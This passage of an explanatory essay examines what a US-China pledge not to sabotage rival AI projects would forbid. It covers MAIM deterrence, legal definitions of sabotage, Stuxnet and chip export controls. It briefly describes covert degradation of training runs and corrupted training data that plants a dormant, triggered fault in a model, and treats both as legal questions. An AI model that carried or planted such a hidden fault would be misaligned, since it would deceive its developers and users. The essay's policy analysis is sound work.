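# Which hostile acts a pledge against sabotaging rival AI would cover

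## What a non-sabotage pledge would be

A non-sabotage pledge is a state's public promise, made alone or alongside a rival's, not to sabotage the rival's advanced artificial intelligence (AI) projects. Discussion of the idea mostly concerns the United States and China, the two leading AI powers, each of which might fear what the other would do with a large lead. The pledge is easy to state, but it is much harder to define what it would forbid. Governments already slow a rival's AI work or put it at risk in many ways, from refusing to sell chips to keeping hidden access to networks, and they disagree about which of these count as sabotage.

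### What an AI project depends on

A frontier AI project is an attempt to build a model at least as capable as the best existing ones. The developer trains the model by passing enormous amounts of data through specialised chips, often for months, while software adjusts billions of numbers inside the model to improve its answers. Anyone who copies these numbers, called the model weights, can run the model without having paid to train it. The chips are in data centres, the largest of which need as much electricity as a city, so a project depends on power stations, grid connections and cooling. It also depends on a fairly small number of researchers and engineers who know how to train models at this scale.

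A rival could strike at any of these. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) point out that the hardware costs billions of dollars and that the data centres are open to conventional attack because they are too big and too hot to bury easily. They call security at most AI companies remarkably lax and think powerful states could block the supply of the best chips for months or years. Both work at the Center for AI Safety, a US non-profit, and their essay defends threats of sabotage, so they had reason to stress the weak points.

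*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026), a study of how the United States could reassure its rivals, gives two reasons why a promise between governments would matter even though private companies run these projects in the United States. First, the US government already buys from the companies, having made awards to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI with a ceiling of $200 million. Second, a rival may see a company as an arm of the state whether or not it is one, as Chinese military researchers did with Google DeepMind after its AlphaGo program reached superhuman strength at the board game Go. A pledge that protected only government laboratories would therefore leave out most of what the other side cares about.

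### A promise without inspectors

The pledge would be declaratory. A government would state publicly what it will not do, without a treaty, inspections or an agreed penalty for breaking the pledge.

Such promises can still be somewhat credible. Patell and Guest call a commitment credible when adversaries believe that the state will uphold it. They describe a mechanism that scholars of international relations call tying hands, in which a state arranges to be penalized if it later breaks its word but not if it keeps it. A public statement does this by putting the state's reputation at risk. A government with a record of restraint is easier to believe, and one that values its reputation has a reason to keep its promise. The penalties that voters or other governments impose on a leader who breaks a promise are called audience costs. Patell and Guest cite a survey experiment by Takei (2025), which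 concluded that these costs can make assurances credible as well as threats. A private assurance from one diplomat to another exposes the state to much less risk of such penalties. It is a standard example of cheap talk, a statement that proves little because making it carries no penalty.

Patell and Guest examine a related promise, that the United States would not use very powerful AI to threaten other countries' survival, and they doubt that reputation alone could secure it. Several of their doubts also apply to a non-sabotage pledge. American voters might not punish a president for deceiving a foreign adversary, particularly if the deception worked. Governments change, and so do the aims of the people in them. Most importantly, a government has to lose more than it gains by breaking the promise. The gain from breaking a non-sabotage pledge would be largest when a government became convinced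 that its rival was about to pull far ahead, and a government that expected to be subjugated would not worry much about its reputation.

That is an extreme case, though. Patell and Guest argue that reassurance is more feasible when the adversary is unsure whether AI could bring dominance, whether the leading state is on course for it, and whether that state would abuse it. A modest gain in confidence may then be enough to keep a frightened government from acting. A non-sabotage pledge would probably help most in such a period and rather little in the last weeks of a race.

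Because nothing would enforce the pledge, its effect would depend on how the rival reads it. At the May 2026 summit in Beijing between US President Donald Trump and Chinese President Xi Jinping, the two governments adopted the same phrase, "a constructive relationship of strategic stability." Liu, a China specialist at the Council on Foreign Relations, compared their official accounts in *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing* and found that they meant different things by it. Washington presented a package of deals, while Beijing presented a doctrine. Liu calls the ambiguity mutually useful, but in a pledge against sabotage it would be a hazard, because one government would carry on with something it believed it had never given up and the other would conclude that it had been lied to.

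### The threat the pledge would answer

Such a promise is meant to stop a state that thinks it is losing from sabotaging its rival. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), starts from the premise that China would expect near-total disempowerment if the United States alone developed artificial superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at nearly every mental task. A government that believed this might wreck the American project before it succeeded.

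In 2025 Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, founder of the data company Scale AI, turned this fear into a theory of deterrence they called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. The name echoes mutual assured destruction, the Cold War condition in which neither nuclear power could strike first without being destroyed in return. Under MAIM, states hold back from aggressive bids for sole control of superintelligence because they expect rivals to sabotage any such project before it succeeds. Hendrycks and Khoja acknowledge that the likeness to nuclear deterrence is loose, since under MAIM states threaten to act before the other side has attacked anyone, rather than to retaliate after an attack.

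Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang arrange the possible actions on an escalation ladder, which a state would climb only as far as it had to:

1. Espionage. Intelligence services find out what the rival is building and how far it has got. (Copying the model weights themselves goes beyond finding out, and fits this rung less neatly.)
2. Covert sabotage. Insiders or hackers quietly degrade the training of a model, so that it turns out worse than it should and its developers may not know why.
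3. Overt cyberattack. The attacker disrupts a data centre, or the services that it relies on, in a way that the victim can plainly see.
4. Physical attack on data centres, which the three authors think is probably unnecessary.
5. Wider hostilities, including threats against things that have nothing to do with AI.

Hendrycks and Khoja write that each escalation also signals to the rival that alarm is growing and that worse may follow. They would tie the more severe threats to particular conduct, chiefly an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research with no people involved and each generation builds the next. They also want states to discuss where the lines lie and to open their projects to verification. Because MAIM works only if the projects stay vulnerable, they want states to avoid hardening them against sabotage in ways that a rival could take for a drastic escalation.

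Three researchers at RAND, a US policy research organisation, objected almost at once. In *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) called the threat of sabotage "unilateral and coercive" (quoted by Hendrycks and Khoja) and doubted that it would work. As Mazarr restates the argument in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, neither country could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets on the other's territory without using nuclear weapons. Neither could count on intelligence good enough to justify starting a war, since there is no obvious threshold for attacking. Each side would be close to paranoid about the other, and a misreading could set off the conflict that the threat was supposed to prevent.

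Hendrycks and Khoja reject the charge of coercion. They argue that the coercive party is the state seeking total dominance through superintelligence, and that a rival threatening to disable its project is defending itself by trying to keep some balance of power. They concede that few people yet regard building superintelligence as a grave escalation, but they expect norms to shift as governments grasp what is at stake. They regard misjudgement and poor intelligence as dangers of any race to superintelligence, with or without MAIM.

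The reply is persuasive only if the rival's project is a bid for dominance and the threatening state can tell. Mazarr disputes the first condition, expecting superintelligence to arrive through many small steps, unevenly across fields, with no single moment at which one country could seize control. Mazarr also reads most reports on Chinese official thinking as showing no sense of an approaching strategic defeat, which is hard to reconcile with the IAPS premise. The self-defence argument also matters for drafting a pledge, because a government that accepts the argument may promise not to sabotage and still believe that the promise lapses in an emergency, just as a promise not to use force leaves room for self-defence.

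Mazarr's alternative, published in early 2026, comes closest to a non-sabotage pledge. It begins with what Mazarr calls a mirror image of MAIM, in which each of the two governments would formally commit "not to preempt the other's AI progress". Washington could adopt this as official doctrine. Mazarr expects little from these commitments alone, because the two countries trust each other too little, and treats them as a base for further measures. The plan relies mainly on resilience, with states dispersing, concealing and hardening their AI infrastructure until nobody could expect to disable it in a single attack. Under MAIM, states are supposed to be careful about such hardening. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026), also written at RAND, relies on resilience in much the same way. Mazarr's pledge and resilience measures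 support each other, since a government gives up little by renouncing an attack that would probably fail.

Mazarr also wants the United States to learn as much as possible about AI programmes in China. Espionage, the bottom rung of the MAIM ladder, would therefore continue under the pledge, and American spying would increase. Hendrycks and Khoja add that intelligence services and military cyber commands routinely spy on rivals' technology and prepare to disrupt it, even when little is at stake. A pledge would have to specify whether that preparation may continue.

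Attribution is a particular difficulty for the pledge because the pledge rests on reputation. If nobody can establish who ruined a training run, or whether anyone did, the state that broke its word loses nothing. Hendrycks and Khoja say that MAIM, by contrast, can work without attribution, because a developer who fears sabotage has reason to be cautious whoever the saboteur might be.

### Where diplomacy stands in December 2026

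No state appears to have made a non-sabotage pledge, but the United States and China have begun to discuss AI at the highest level. At their May summit, Trump and Xi agreed that their governments would hold a dialogue on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). In September, after three days of meetings in Washington, the two countries agreed to set up a communication channel for AI-related incidents, hold an AI dialogue in November, and sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026).

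Of these, the incident channel is the most relevant to sabotage, since a government that suspected foreign interference in a training run might be able to raise it there. It is unclear whether the channel would cover this, because the White House fact sheet does not define an incident (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). Stan also quotes Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, warning that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". A declaratory pledge might meet less opposition of this kind than a treaty would, since it needs no international body. Even so, within a week of the summit Trump had rejected calls to work with China on AI safety, according to The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026).

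Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that humans should always take part in major military decisions and that AI should not launch major operations by itself, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Nine days later, Udinmwen (2026) noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government had explained how this would work in practice. The understanding covers who decides on an attack but not what they may attack, so a missile strike on a data centre would comply with it if a general ordered the strike. Bessent also said that the understanding had nothing to do with competition between the two countries, and three days before the leaders met, the US Commerce Department had tightened China's access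 to advanced chips. The next meeting is due in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

### The acts in dispute

A government can hold back a rival's AI in many ways. It can withhold chips, computing services, models, tools or expertise that it controls (input denial), or stop researchers from moving to the rival or working with it. It can steal model weights, or copy some of a model's abilities by training another model on its outputs (distillation). It can keep a hidden foothold in the rival's network for later spying or disruption (pre-positioned access), or secretly alter hardware or software before delivery (supply-chain tampering). It can use remote disabling, a function that lets a seller or a government switch off or limit a chip after the sale. It can also destroy things with code or explosives.

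Nearly everyone would call the last of these sabotage. People agree less about the others, even when they are on the same side of the argument. The original MAIM strategy treats keeping advanced chips from spreading as nonproliferation, which it separates from deterrence by sabotage. But Hendrycks and Khoja include the ease with which powerful states could block the supply of chips among the reasons AI projects are vulnerable to "state sabotage", and they do not say whether they mean a blockade or a refusal to sell. China could sign a pledge believing that it ruled out both, while the United States believed that it ruled out only the blockade.

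## Three definitions of sabotage

A blockade and a refusal to sell could leave a rival equally short of chips. Whether a non-sabotage pledge would rule out either depends on what the signatories mean by sabotage, and three definitions cover most of what they could mean:

- The destruction-only definition: sabotage is physical destruction, or permanent deletion or disabling, of a rival's AI facilities, equipment, models or data.
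- The interference definition: sabotage is any unauthorised act that impairs the working of systems a rival already has, including covert and reversible impairment.
- The hindrance definition: sabotage is any deliberate act meant to slow a rival's AI development, including refusing to sell to it.

A missile strike on a working data centre, meant to slow a rival, is sabotage under all three definitions, while a refusal to sell chips is sabotage only under the hindrance definition. The narrower definitions do not always fall within the broader ones. Blowing up a half-built data centre destroys a facility, yet it may not impair any system the rival already has. A government hacker who accidentally crashes a training run while looking for something else commits interference but not hindrance, because the crash impairs a working system but was not meant to slow anyone.

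"Unauthorised" must also be defined as without the consent of whoever operates the systems. Otherwise, a government could authorise its own hackers, and their acts would not count as unauthorised.

Writers on AI rivalry seldom choose between these meanings. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) describe a scenario where AI advances slowly because countries threaten each other's projects. Sabotage in this scenario consists of "substantial actions to interfere with AI development". This phrase falls between the interference and hindrance definitions, since a government can interfere with a country's AI development without touching its machines. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) count both covertly degrading training runs and physical attacks as sabotage. That is close to the interference definition, but they were describing a threat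 and did not need an exact definition.

### Wording that governments have already used

India and Pakistan made a roughly similar pledge about nuclear installations. The *India-Pakistan Non-Attack Agreement* (1988) requires each country to refrain from "any action aimed at causing the destruction of, or damage to," a nuclear installation in the other. It also bans encouraging such an action or taking part in it indirectly, so neither government may use a proxy.

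The 1988 agreement between India and Pakistan not to attack each other's nuclear facilities is the diplomatic text closest to the destruction-only definition, though it is slightly wider because it also covers repairable damage. It lists the protected facilities, including reactors, fuel fabrication plants, enrichment and reprocessing facilities, and stores of radioactive material, but it does not define "damage". That hardly mattered in 1988, when the obvious way to damage a reactor was to bomb it. A lawyer reading the agreement today would have to decide whether malicious code had damaged an enrichment plant if it shut the plant for a week but left every machine intact.

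The agreement has lasted nonetheless. *Assessing the Efficacy of the India-Pakistan Agreement on Prohibition of Attack*, a University of Maryland study that draws on declassified documents and interviews, concludes that both countries have complied consistently, in peace and in conflict. Dalton (2017), in *Modernize the South Asia Nuclear Facility "Non-Attack" Agreement*, thinks the agreement has become merely symbolic. It has no verification provisions, and analysts in both countries believe the facility lists the two governments exchange every January are incomplete. Neither government is likely to tell the other where it keeps its warheads, and Dalton expects each would target the other's weapons sites in an escalating conflict, whether or not the agreement covered them.

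Both judgements can be right, since a promise may hold for decades while leaving out the places an enemy would most want to hit. An AI pledge that relied on lists would have the same problem. Locations would also be harder to specify, because copies of the same model weights can sit in several places at once, whereas India and Pakistan can exchange a single latitude and longitude for each reactor.

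Criminal law defines the act in more detail. Section 12 of the UK's *National Security Act 2023* makes it an offence to damage an asset for a purpose prejudicial to the safety or interests of the United Kingdom, if the conduct has the required link to a foreign power. Damage may be permanent or temporary, and includes destruction, alteration, contamination, interference, and any loss of or reduction in access, availability, function, utility or reliability. Assets can be intangible, and expressly include electronic systems and information. Slowing a training cluster by a tenth for a weekend would therefore be damage. Section 18 of the same Act makes it an offence to prepare for sabotage, which is relevant to implants that have not yet caused damage.

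Of the laws considered here, section 12 comes closest to the interference definition. The British government's factsheet on the offence, *Sabotage*, mentions data centres among the systems saboteurs might damage. It also gives an invented case in which a contractor at a nuclear energy company skips compulsory safety procedures on a foreign power's instructions, and the site has to shut down.

Section 12, however, does not require the conduct to be unauthorised. Read literally, its reference to a reduction in access might cover a foreign government ordering its cloud companies to stop serving a British laboratory, which most people would call a trade measure. A prosecution needs the consent of the Attorney General, who can screen out cases Parliament never had in mind. A pledge between states would have no such official, so a drafter who borrowed the British list would need to add a requirement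 that the conduct be unauthorised.

The main American peacetime statute, *18 USC 2155*, is narrower. It punishes anyone who wilfully "injures, destroys, contaminates or infects" national-defence material, premises or utilities, with intent to injure, interfere with or obstruct the national defence. Interference is therefore part of the required intent, not one of the forbidden acts. Congress was thinking of germ warfare when it added contamination to the companion wartime statute in 1954, though a prosecutor might try to apply "infects" to computer viruses. The section would protect a commercial data centre only if the centre counted as national-defence premises or fell into another protected category.

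Congress wrote a wider offence in another section of the same chapter of *Title 18—Crimes and Criminal Procedure*, which punishes anyone who "willfully interferes with the operation or use" of a harbour-defence system, even if the equipment is not damaged. The section also protects harbour defences still under construction, and a pledge based on the interference definition might need a similar clause for half-built data centres.

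Governments wrote these statutes to protect their countries from enemies, not to limit their own agents abroad. The United Nations' *Report of the Group of Governmental Experts* (2015), which experts from 20 states, including China and the United States, adopted by consensus, does contain such a limit. Under norm 13(f), a state should not carry out or knowingly support cyber activity that deliberately damages critical infrastructure or "otherwise impairs" its use in serving the public. The quoted phrase covers interference that causes no damage. Because Chinese and American experts both accepted this wording, the norm is probably the best precedent for a pledge that uses the interference definition.

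The norm would still leave much of an AI project exposed. It is voluntary and deals only with cyber activity, so it does not cover a bombing. It may also not cover a cluster of chips training an unreleased model, which, unlike a power station, may provide no services to the public. A government could try to close this gap by declaring its AI systems critical. The United Nations' *Report of the Group of Governmental Experts on Advancing Responsible State Behaviour* (2021) leaves each state to decide which of its infrastructure is critical. Its examples include energy, water and telecommunications but not AI, although it states that the list does not exclude other infrastructure. Washington has already moved in this direction. *The AI Sovereignty Paradox* (Kurosaki, 2026) notes that an executive order of June 2026 directs federal agencies to prioritise the cyber defence of AI systems as critical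 national infrastructure.

A more serious limit is that norm 13(f) applies only to a state's activity "contrary to its obligations under international law". A state that impairs another's infrastructure can claim that it acted lawfully, and international lawyers disagree about when such acts are lawful.

### Stopping a machine without breaking it

Their disagreement is about sovereignty, a state's authority over its own territory. If agents of one state enter another and blow up a computer, they violate its sovereignty. It is less clear whether they do so if they disable the computer from their own country. The answer matters because a violation entitles the victim to take countermeasures, which are proportionate, otherwise unlawful acts meant to make the offender stop. Without a violation, the victim is limited to lawful responses such as sanctions and the expulsion of diplomats.

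The best-known attempt at an answer is the Tallinn Manual, a nonbinding work that one group of legal experts published in 2013 and a second, more international group expanded in 2017. Michael Schmitt, who directed the project, recounts its debates in Just Security's *In Defense of Sovereignty in Cyberspace*. The first group agreed that a state's cyber operation violates sovereignty if it causes damage, but could not agree about malware that causes no physical damage. A majority of the second group was willing to include operations that interfere "in a relatively permanent way" with how the target functions. The group could not agree on exactly what loss of function meant, or on whether anything milder violates sovereignty.

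Some of the experts would also have included operations that make programs run differently, delete data without wider consequences, or cause a temporary but significant loss of function. Their view is close to the interference definition, while the majority's requirement of a relatively permanent effect is closer to the destruction-only definition. The experts did agree that cyber espionage does not in itself violate sovereignty.

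Governments have since taken positions all along this range. The NATO-accredited Cooperative Cyber Defence Centre of Excellence (CCDCOE) collects them in *Sovereignty*. Canada thinks an operation that forces the victim to reboot a computer or reinstall its operating system is probably not a violation, but one whose significant harmful effects require the victim to repair or replace physical components is a violation. Germany would count some substantial impairments of software alone as violations, above a threshold it does not specify. According to the Cyber Policy Portal, Denmark holds that loss of function may be a violation, depending on its nature, scale and effects.

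France takes the broadest view, counting any unauthorised penetration of its systems as a breach. China's 2021 statement includes among wrongful acts the unauthorised penetration of another state's networks "causing disruption or damage", but the grammar leaves it unclear whether penetration alone would be enough. At least on paper, China already accepts that disruption without damage can be unlawful.

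CCDCOE's *Scenario 03*, a legal exercise about a fictional attack on a power grid, is a good test of these positions. Many households lose electricity for days, and technicians have to visit the affected sites to restart the network by hand, but nothing breaks and nobody is hurt. Under the destruction-only definition, this is not sabotage. A lawyer applying the Canadian position would have to weigh the days without power, which look like significant harm, against the fact that the repair only required restarting the network.

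The United States has avoided saying whether sovereignty is a rule that a cyber operation can break, and the United Kingdom does not accept that such a rule yet exists. Kurosaki, a professor of international law at Tohoku University in Japan, explains both positions as a trade-off. A strict rule would protect a country's own networks but also restrict what its intelligence services could do in foreign ones. Under section 12, a foreign agent who temporarily reduces the reliability of a British computer faces life imprisonment, yet the British government reserves some freedom to operate inside foreign computers, short of coercive intervention or the use of force. A state's criminal code is therefore a poor guide to which acts it would agree to renounce.

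Governments increasingly agree about the extreme cases. ComplexDiscovery's *NATO allies converge on the law of cyber operations* summarises a CCDCOE paper by Agnes Kasper and Karine Veersalu, who found that 27 of NATO's 32 members had taken a position by early 2026, either alone or through the European Union. Most would probably treat physical damage or injury as a breach and negligible effects as no breach, and judge everything in between case by case. Judging case by case would work badly for a pledge, even if it is a sensible way to develop law, because the government doing the judging would usually be the one that believed itself the victim.

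Two governments could pledge not to impair each other's AI systems whether or not international law already forbids it, so they would not have to wait for lawyers to settle that question. The pledge would have to leave out the qualification that weakens norm 13(f). To word it, the governments would still have to decide which features of an act make it sabotage.

### What a definition can turn on

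A definition of sabotage could use six features: the act's effect, its means, the intent behind it, whose property it touches, whether it is secret, and whether anyone can reverse it. No single feature is enough to define sabotage, though each seems important at first.

An invented example shows the problem with defining sabotage by its effect. A developer plans a training run that needs 90 days on 100,000 chips, or 9 million chip-days of work. A rival government can take away 30% of the computing in three ways. It can refuse to sell the developer 30,000 of the chips, so that the run starts with 70,000. It can secretly disable 30,000 chips after the developer has installed them. Or it can interrupt the run without damaging the chips, so that the cluster is idle 30% of the time. In each case the run takes 90 / 0.7 days, or about 129, and the developer loses about 39 days.

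The arithmetic is idealised. It assumes that the work divides evenly among the chips, that the developer cannot find replacements, and that stopping and restarting costs nothing. Real interruptions would probably cost more, because the developer would lose whatever the model had learned since the last saved copy. But a government could always adjust the number of chips it withheld until the delays matched. If its aim in each case is to slow the developer, the definitions classify the acts as follows:

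| Act | Delay | Destruction-only | Interference | Hindrance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusing to sell 30,000 chips | about 39 days | No | No | Yes |
| Secretly disabling 30,000 chips | about 39 days | Only if permanent | Yes | Yes |
| Interrupting 30% of running time | about 39 days | No | Yes | Yes |

Equal effects therefore cannot distinguish a trade measure from sabotage. A pledge that forbade any act delaying the rival by more than 30 days would forbid all three, and one with a limit of 50 days would permit all three. A more detailed description of the effects could say that the refusal leaves the developer with fewer chips and the disabling leaves it with chips that don't work, but this already depends on who had the chips when the act took place, which is a point about property.

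A list of forbidden means, such as explosives and malicious code, would soon be out of date. It would also miss the contractor in the British factsheet, who causes a shutdown by failing to do something. And it would forbid too much, since an intruder can use the same access to copy files or to corrupt them. Existing texts use broader terms, apparently for these reasons. The Indian and Pakistani governments renounced "any action" with the forbidden aim, and section 12 of the British Act refers to "conduct".

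Defining sabotage by intent has more appeal, because people object to sabotage largely for its hostile purpose, but wanting to slow a rival is ordinary in a race. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) argue that countries should not race to build artificial general intelligence, meaning AI at least as capable as the most competent people in every cognitive field. They note that the case for racing, which they oppose, gives a country reason to slow its competitors as well as to speed up its own work. A government could act on that reason by refusing an export licence or by wrecking a training run. Governments also tend to have several motives and can announce the most respectable one, so a seller that withheld 30,000 chips might say that it was keeping them out of weapons. A test of intent would also miss a hacker who crashes a training run by accident. British law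 covers such cases by punishing recklessness too.

A better test is whose property the act affects, and it sorts the three acts in the example as most people would. The unsold chips belong to the seller, and the disabled ones belong to the developer. This test fails when somebody spoils a thing before handing it over. *18 U.S.C. § 2156* (2018), in the sabotage chapter of the US code, makes it a crime to deliberately make defective national-defence material with intent to harm the national defence. The manufacturer may well own the material at the time. A seller who secretly weakened chips before delivery would be in much the same position.

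Developers also depend on many things they do not own. They may rent chips from a cloud company in a third country, and they rarely own the power grid they rely on. In another of the British factsheet's invented cases, foreign agents blow up a gas pipeline abroad that supplies the United Kingdom, and section 12 applies to assets anywhere in the world. The interference definition refers to systems that a rival "already has", which is looser than ownership and would probably include rented chips. It is less clear whether the definition includes the power grid, and a rival does not yet have a chip that is altered in the factory before delivery.

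Secrecy makes a broken promise harder to trace, but it does not turn an act into sabotage, and none of the offences described above requires it. A missile strike announced an hour in advance would still destroy a data centre. A government that privately pressed a supplier to turn a customer away would be acting in secret but would damage nothing.

The destruction-only definition relies on the remaining feature, reversibility, which is misleading in a contest over time. Suppose that saboteurs destroy a transformer and the developer has a spare running within a week. The definition covers this, although the project has lost only seven days. It does not cover the interruptions in the example, because they leave every chip intact, although the developer has lost 39 days that it cannot get back. "Permanent" is also an awkward word for damage to equipment that may be obsolete in a few years, since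 a chip that stays disabled until the race is over might as well have been destroyed. Nor does reversibility distinguish sabotage from trade measures, since a government can reverse a refusal to sell by granting a licence.

A workable definition has to combine features. The destruction-only definition covers a certain kind of effect on the rival's property and, for deletion and disabling, requires the effect to be permanent. The interference definition covers impairing a system in the rival's possession without the rival's consent, and deliberately disregards whether the act is secret or reversible. The hindrance definition depends almost entirely on intent, which is hard to prove, and it forbids a great deal of ordinary competition. Under it, a company that bought up scarce chips on its government's instructions, partly to keep them from the rival, would be a saboteur. The texts compared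 above offer no model for so wide a definition, and the nearest arguments concern economic coercion, which has its own body of law.

### Stuxnet, and a slowdown that breaks nothing

People who disagree about how to define sabotage can usually agree that Stuxnet was an example. Security researchers identified this malicious program in 2010, after it had attacked the uranium enrichment plant at Natanz in Iran. It made some of the plant's centrifuges, which spin rapidly to enrich uranium, run at damaging speeds while the operators saw normal readings. Outside analysts estimated that Iran had to replace about a thousand centrifuges. Journalists and researchers widely attribute the operation to the United States and Israel, but neither government has officially acknowledged it.

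Stuxnet fits all three definitions of sabotage. The attackers used hostile code, kept the operation secret, and evidently meant to hold back Iran's nuclear programme. The attack caused delay and physically destroyed centrifuges that Iran was already running. The damage to those machines was permanent, though Iran could install others.

For the same reason, Stuxnet is not much help in choosing between the definitions. UN Security Council sanctions from the same period, which barred states from supplying Iran with enrichment equipment, were also meant to hold back enrichment and may have done so. But they broke nothing that Iran had, and few people outside Iran would call them sabotage. This suggests that intent and delay are not enough to make an act sabotage in ordinary usage. Stuxnet both interfered with the centrifuges and destroyed them, so the comparison does not show which of the two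 made the decisive difference.

Telling the two apart requires a case in which the attack destroys nothing. Suppose intruders get into the systems that manage a training cluster and slow it to 70% of its proper speed. The developer's engineers blame faulty equipment. When the intruders withdraw, the cluster recovers completely, and the run finishes around day 129. This invented case resembles the covert sabotage on the MAIM escalation ladder.

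Under the destruction-only definition, the intruders have not committed sabotage, because they destroyed no facility or equipment and did not permanently delete or disable anything. Under the interference definition they plainly have, because they impaired a system the rival was using, without its consent. The existing texts divide along similar lines. Section 12 of the British Act would cover a temporary reduction in function if its other conditions were met. An American prosecutor relying on section 2155 would have to persuade a court that slowing a computer "injures" it. France would find a breach of sovereignty as soon as the intruders got in. For the majority of the second Tallinn group, a loss of function that ended when the intruders left would hardly count as relatively permanent, and on Canada's view an operation that did not even require a reboot would probably be lawful.

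The case becomes harder if the intruders leave something behind, such as corrupted training data that makes the finished model worse than it should have been. The developer could restore the data from a clean copy and train again. Lawyers could then disagree about whether the attack had permanently disabled a model or only wasted three months.

Kurosaki discusses a version in which the corrupted data gives the model a hidden fault that stays dormant until triggered. Under the Tallinn approach, nobody could demonstrate a loss of function until the fault appeared, perhaps years later, although a defender of the approach could argue that the model was defective from the start. The interference definition has a similar weakness, because it requires an act to impair how a system works, and the model works normally until the trigger comes. The British list of damage includes "alteration", so the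 harm would date from the day the intruders changed the data.

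## Export controls and other refusals to supply

Stuxnet damaged machines that Iran was already running. The main American restraint on Chinese AI instead keeps machines from reaching Chinese developers, and the US government imposes it openly through published licensing rules. A plain refusal to sell is sabotage only under the hindrance definition. The newest American rules go further by restricting whom companies in other countries may serve, and a proposed law would stop manufacturers from repairing machines that Chinese factories have already bought.

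### The rules in December 2026

The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security licenses exports of goods with both civilian and military uses. Its authority comes from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which lawmakers deliberately drafted in broad terms, according to Cremean's law-review note *AI Export Controls* (2025).

The current controls on AI hardware date from October 2022, when the Bureau restricted China's access to advanced chips, supercomputer components and some chipmaking equipment. It later extended them to Macau, as Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items Expanded* records. In 2024 it issued *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls*, which extended the controls to more chipmaking items made outside the United States. In its last days, the Biden administration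 published the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), which would have required licences for chips worldwide and controlled the weights of some closed models. The Trump administration never enforced the framework and formally scrapped most of it, including the control on weights, in November 2026.

In practice, the most powerful chip that can be sold to China itself is Nvidia's H200, a processor used to train and run advanced models. Until January 2026, the Bureau presumed that it would refuse licences for the H200. *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) introduced case-by-case review for the H200, its equivalents and weaker chips. The main limit is that a chip's total processing performance (TPP) must be below 21,000. TPP is the chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works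 on. The H200's TPP is about 15,800, based on Nvidia's published speeds. The leading chips of Nvidia's newer Blackwell generation are well over the limit, and the Bureau still presumes that it will refuse licences for them.

The exporter must also certify that sales to China will not delay orders from American customers, and it may ship to China and Macau no more than half as many of the chips as it has shipped to customers in the United States. An independent American laboratory must test samples. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes the chips, which incur a 25% tariff when they pass through the United States on their way to China, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026).

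Until November these limits applied to buying chips but not to renting them. The Bureau advised in 2009 and again in 2014 that providing computing power over a network was not an export, as the law firm Wiley recounts in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Chinese company that could not buy advanced chips could therefore use them in someone else's data centre in Malaysia or Singapore.

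A rule in force since 19 November 2026 largely closes that route. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that anyone now needs a licence to export or transfer advanced chips anywhere in the world if they know the chips will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing to companies headquartered in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. "Significant" means more than 12 million TPP, or about 760 H200 chips, compared with 100,000 chips in the invented training run used earlier to compare the definitions. Data centres that share work across a network count as one. The requirement also applies if the chips' owner later puts them to a different use, or if the chips are built into a foreign-made machine.

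Data centres that already served such customers have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a licence. The rule also requires licences for shipments of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the Bureau sees a high risk that someone will pass them on to China. Stan (2026), in *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, notes exemptions for American companies that file monthly reports and for the recommendation systems of online shops and social media. Countries that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions or new licensing rules.

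The next target of US export controls is chipmaking tools, the most advanced of which come only from the Dutch company ASML. *Dutch PM to Press Trump on MATCH Act* (Faisal, 2026) describes a bill that would make US allies match Washington's restrictions on selling these tools to China or face US controls on their own tools. It would also end repairs, software updates and training for machines already in Chinese factories. The bill has support from both parties and puts up to $9 billion of ASML's sales at risk, according to *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (IO+, 2026).

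The US government controls access to finished American models less formally. Technology-policy scholar Mark MacCarthy, in his July 2026 opinion piece *How the US and China Can Step Back from the Battle*, describes a "de-facto licensing regime" in which officials use export controls to decide whether a model goes to the public, to approved users or to nobody. American developers do not officially offer their models in China anyway, but many researchers there use them through foreign intermediaries.

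### The case that the controls are sabotage

The argument has three premises: the controls aim to slow a rival's AI, they do slow it, and an act with that aim and that effect is sabotage.

Officials have come close to stating the first premise. In September 2022, a few weeks before the first controls, Jake Sullivan, then the US national security adviser, said that the United States had to keep as large a lead as possible in technologies such as advanced chips. In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security referred to the need to maintain American technological superiority. It said its conditions for H200 sales were partly meant to ensure that China's advanced computing capabilities "do not exceed the capabilities or supply capacity of the United States". A country can keep a lead by moving faster, but withholding a chip from China helps American AI only if an American developer gets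 the chip instead. Otherwise it helps the lead only by holding China back.

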